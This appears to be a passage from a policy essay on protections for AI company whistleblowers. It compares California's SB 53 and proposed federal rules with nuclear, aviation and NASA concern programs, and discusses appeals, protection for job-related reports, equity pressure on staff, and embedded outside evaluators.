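SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify who should investigate a concern, so a company could assign investigations to its own lawyers, as TVA did with harassment complaints at Watts Bar. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a channel independent of both executives and lawyers, preferably under the board. A company could object that lawyers know how to protect confidential evidence and that board members don't have time to run a reporting office. A concerns manager with direct access to the board, comparable to the Hanford manager's access to the head of the organization, would meet both objections.

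SB 53 does not require a right of appeal either. An employee who gets a poor answer can complain to the Attorney General but, unlike a NASA employee, cannot require managers above the project to reconsider the evidence. A technical dispute might therefore reach the state before anyone senior has examined it.

AI companies are also not required to review a dismissal before it takes effect, as Millstone's review board did. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Colleagues cannot tell who is right. An independent review beforehand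 could have stopped the dismissal if it was unjust, or given colleagues a reason to trust it if it was fair.

Unlike aviation safety action programs, no AI law or framework described here gives a regulator or a union a say in what happens to each report. An outsider with that role at an AI developer might find it hard to keep commercial secrets, but the FAA's representatives also see sensitive information about competing airlines.

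From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymize the disclosures, which protects the employees but may prevent readers from comparing companies. The NRC's counts by site drew attention to Saint Lucie in 2024, and a single total for all AI developers could hide a similar rise at one of them. The report will also leave out concerns raised only within a company, so outsiders will not be able to compare internal reports with external ones.

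### When raising concerns is part of the job

Many of the people best placed to warn about a model are paid to look for its faults. Lawyers call what employees say as part of their normal work "duty speech." A company that fires a tester over an unwelcome result may argue that reporting it was part of her job, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch say that US states protect duty speech inconsistently, and they want the law to protect it explicitly.

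Without protection for reports made as part of the job, the law could protect an accountant who happened to hear about a dangerous test better than the researcher who ran it. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from employees responsible for risk, and most of their reports will be part of their job. This part of the act does not specify whether it covers such job-related reports, but a court could reasonably read it to include them, since it would otherwise protect very little. California's general whistleblower law expressly covers disclosures that are part of an employee's job, but only if they concern a violation of law.

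Employers have a reasonable worry too. Ganz and Koch would also have the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure. A safety researcher might make protected reports about risks every week, so together the two rules would make the law presume retaliation whenever her employer dismissed, demoted or disciplined her.

That seems acceptable if the company can rebut it. Careful records of poor work would often be enough, and a company that assesses its safety staff fairly should have them. The alternative is worse because it would let a company punish its testers for the findings it hired them to make. Nuclear rules avoid much of this problem by protecting anyone who gives an employer information about a possible violation.

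### Why staff may still keep quiet

There is little evidence on whether AI staff trust their employers' concern channels. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, began a campaign asking six leading developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and eventually data on outcomes. All six said they had internal channels and protected people from retaliation. Only OpenAI had published its policy, which it did after the public outcry over its exit contracts. None published data on outcomes.

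The campaign compared how open the companies were about their policies, not how good the policies were, and an unpublished policy might be excellent. But job candidates can't compare policies they can't read, and outsiders can't point out flaws such as an investigator who reports to the head of the project. Publishing the policies should reveal few commercial secrets because they consist of procedures and promises. Outcome data are harder to publish because members of a small team might recognize the person who raised a single case.

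The initiative also interviewed current and former AI staff, and reported that many did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it. The interviewees, like the respondents to the initiative's anonymous survey, had chosen to talk to an organization that helps whistleblowers, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. The NRC's interviews with about 75 people in one department at Saint Lucie gave a much better idea of how far fear had spread there.

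AI staff have an unusual financial reason to be cautious about raising concerns. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, so the value of roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year depends on the company's success. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign the company's exit contract.

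In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that complained about broad confidentiality agreements. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but a report can still hurt the share price.

Staff from abroad may also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. A nuclear worker who wins back a job after two years has been able to fight the case from home, but a dismissed foreign researcher might have to leave the country before their case is decided. Ganz and Koch recommend temporary permission to remain for whistleblowers with a credible case.

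### Could embedded evaluators do what Millstone's overseer did?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI pledged to match that commitment. The evaluators would help answer a common criticism of AI developers, that nobody outside can check their claims before a release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the companies' pledges to slow development among several voluntary measures that followed a month of warnings and security incidents.

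Little Harbor, the firm that watched Millstone, checked technical work, interviewed hundreds of employees about whether they could raise concerns, and looked into suspected retaliation. AI evaluators with access only to models and test results could discover that a test was weak, but they would not learn that a researcher had noticed the weakness and was afraid to mention it. To do Little Harbor's job, they would need to speak to staff privately, see the records of concerns, and have someone on the team who understood both workplaces and AI.

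Little Harbor also reported to the company and the NRC at the same time. None of the 12 frameworks in the 2025 assessment committed the developer to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The new pledges may lead to better terms. Companies can fairly insist that the public version of a report leave out details that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but they could send the full report to a government agency. If the company can edit the only version released outside it, it could rewrite the evaluators' findings, as the concerns program at Watts Bar did with investigators' findings.

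The greatest difference is in how much power the outside overseers have. Only the NRC could end Little Harbor's oversight, and Millstone's reactors stayed shut until the company had satisfied the NRC. An AI developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave unless a contract prevents it. The contract could also require the developer to wait for the evaluators' report before a release. The developer would lose some time, but staff would know that an evaluator's objection could delay a release.

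The FRONTIER Act would add some government authority over AI companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create an official in the Commerce Department who could license independent organizations to assess these companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September 2026 the bill was waiting for a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped for in November.

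Even if the bill passed, an evaluator who found that researchers were afraid to challenge a release could only report it to the government. The commerce secretary would probably have to wait for evidence of an imminent catastrophe before acting, and employees' fear would rarely meet that test. At Millstone, the NRC could act solely because workers were afraid to raise concerns.
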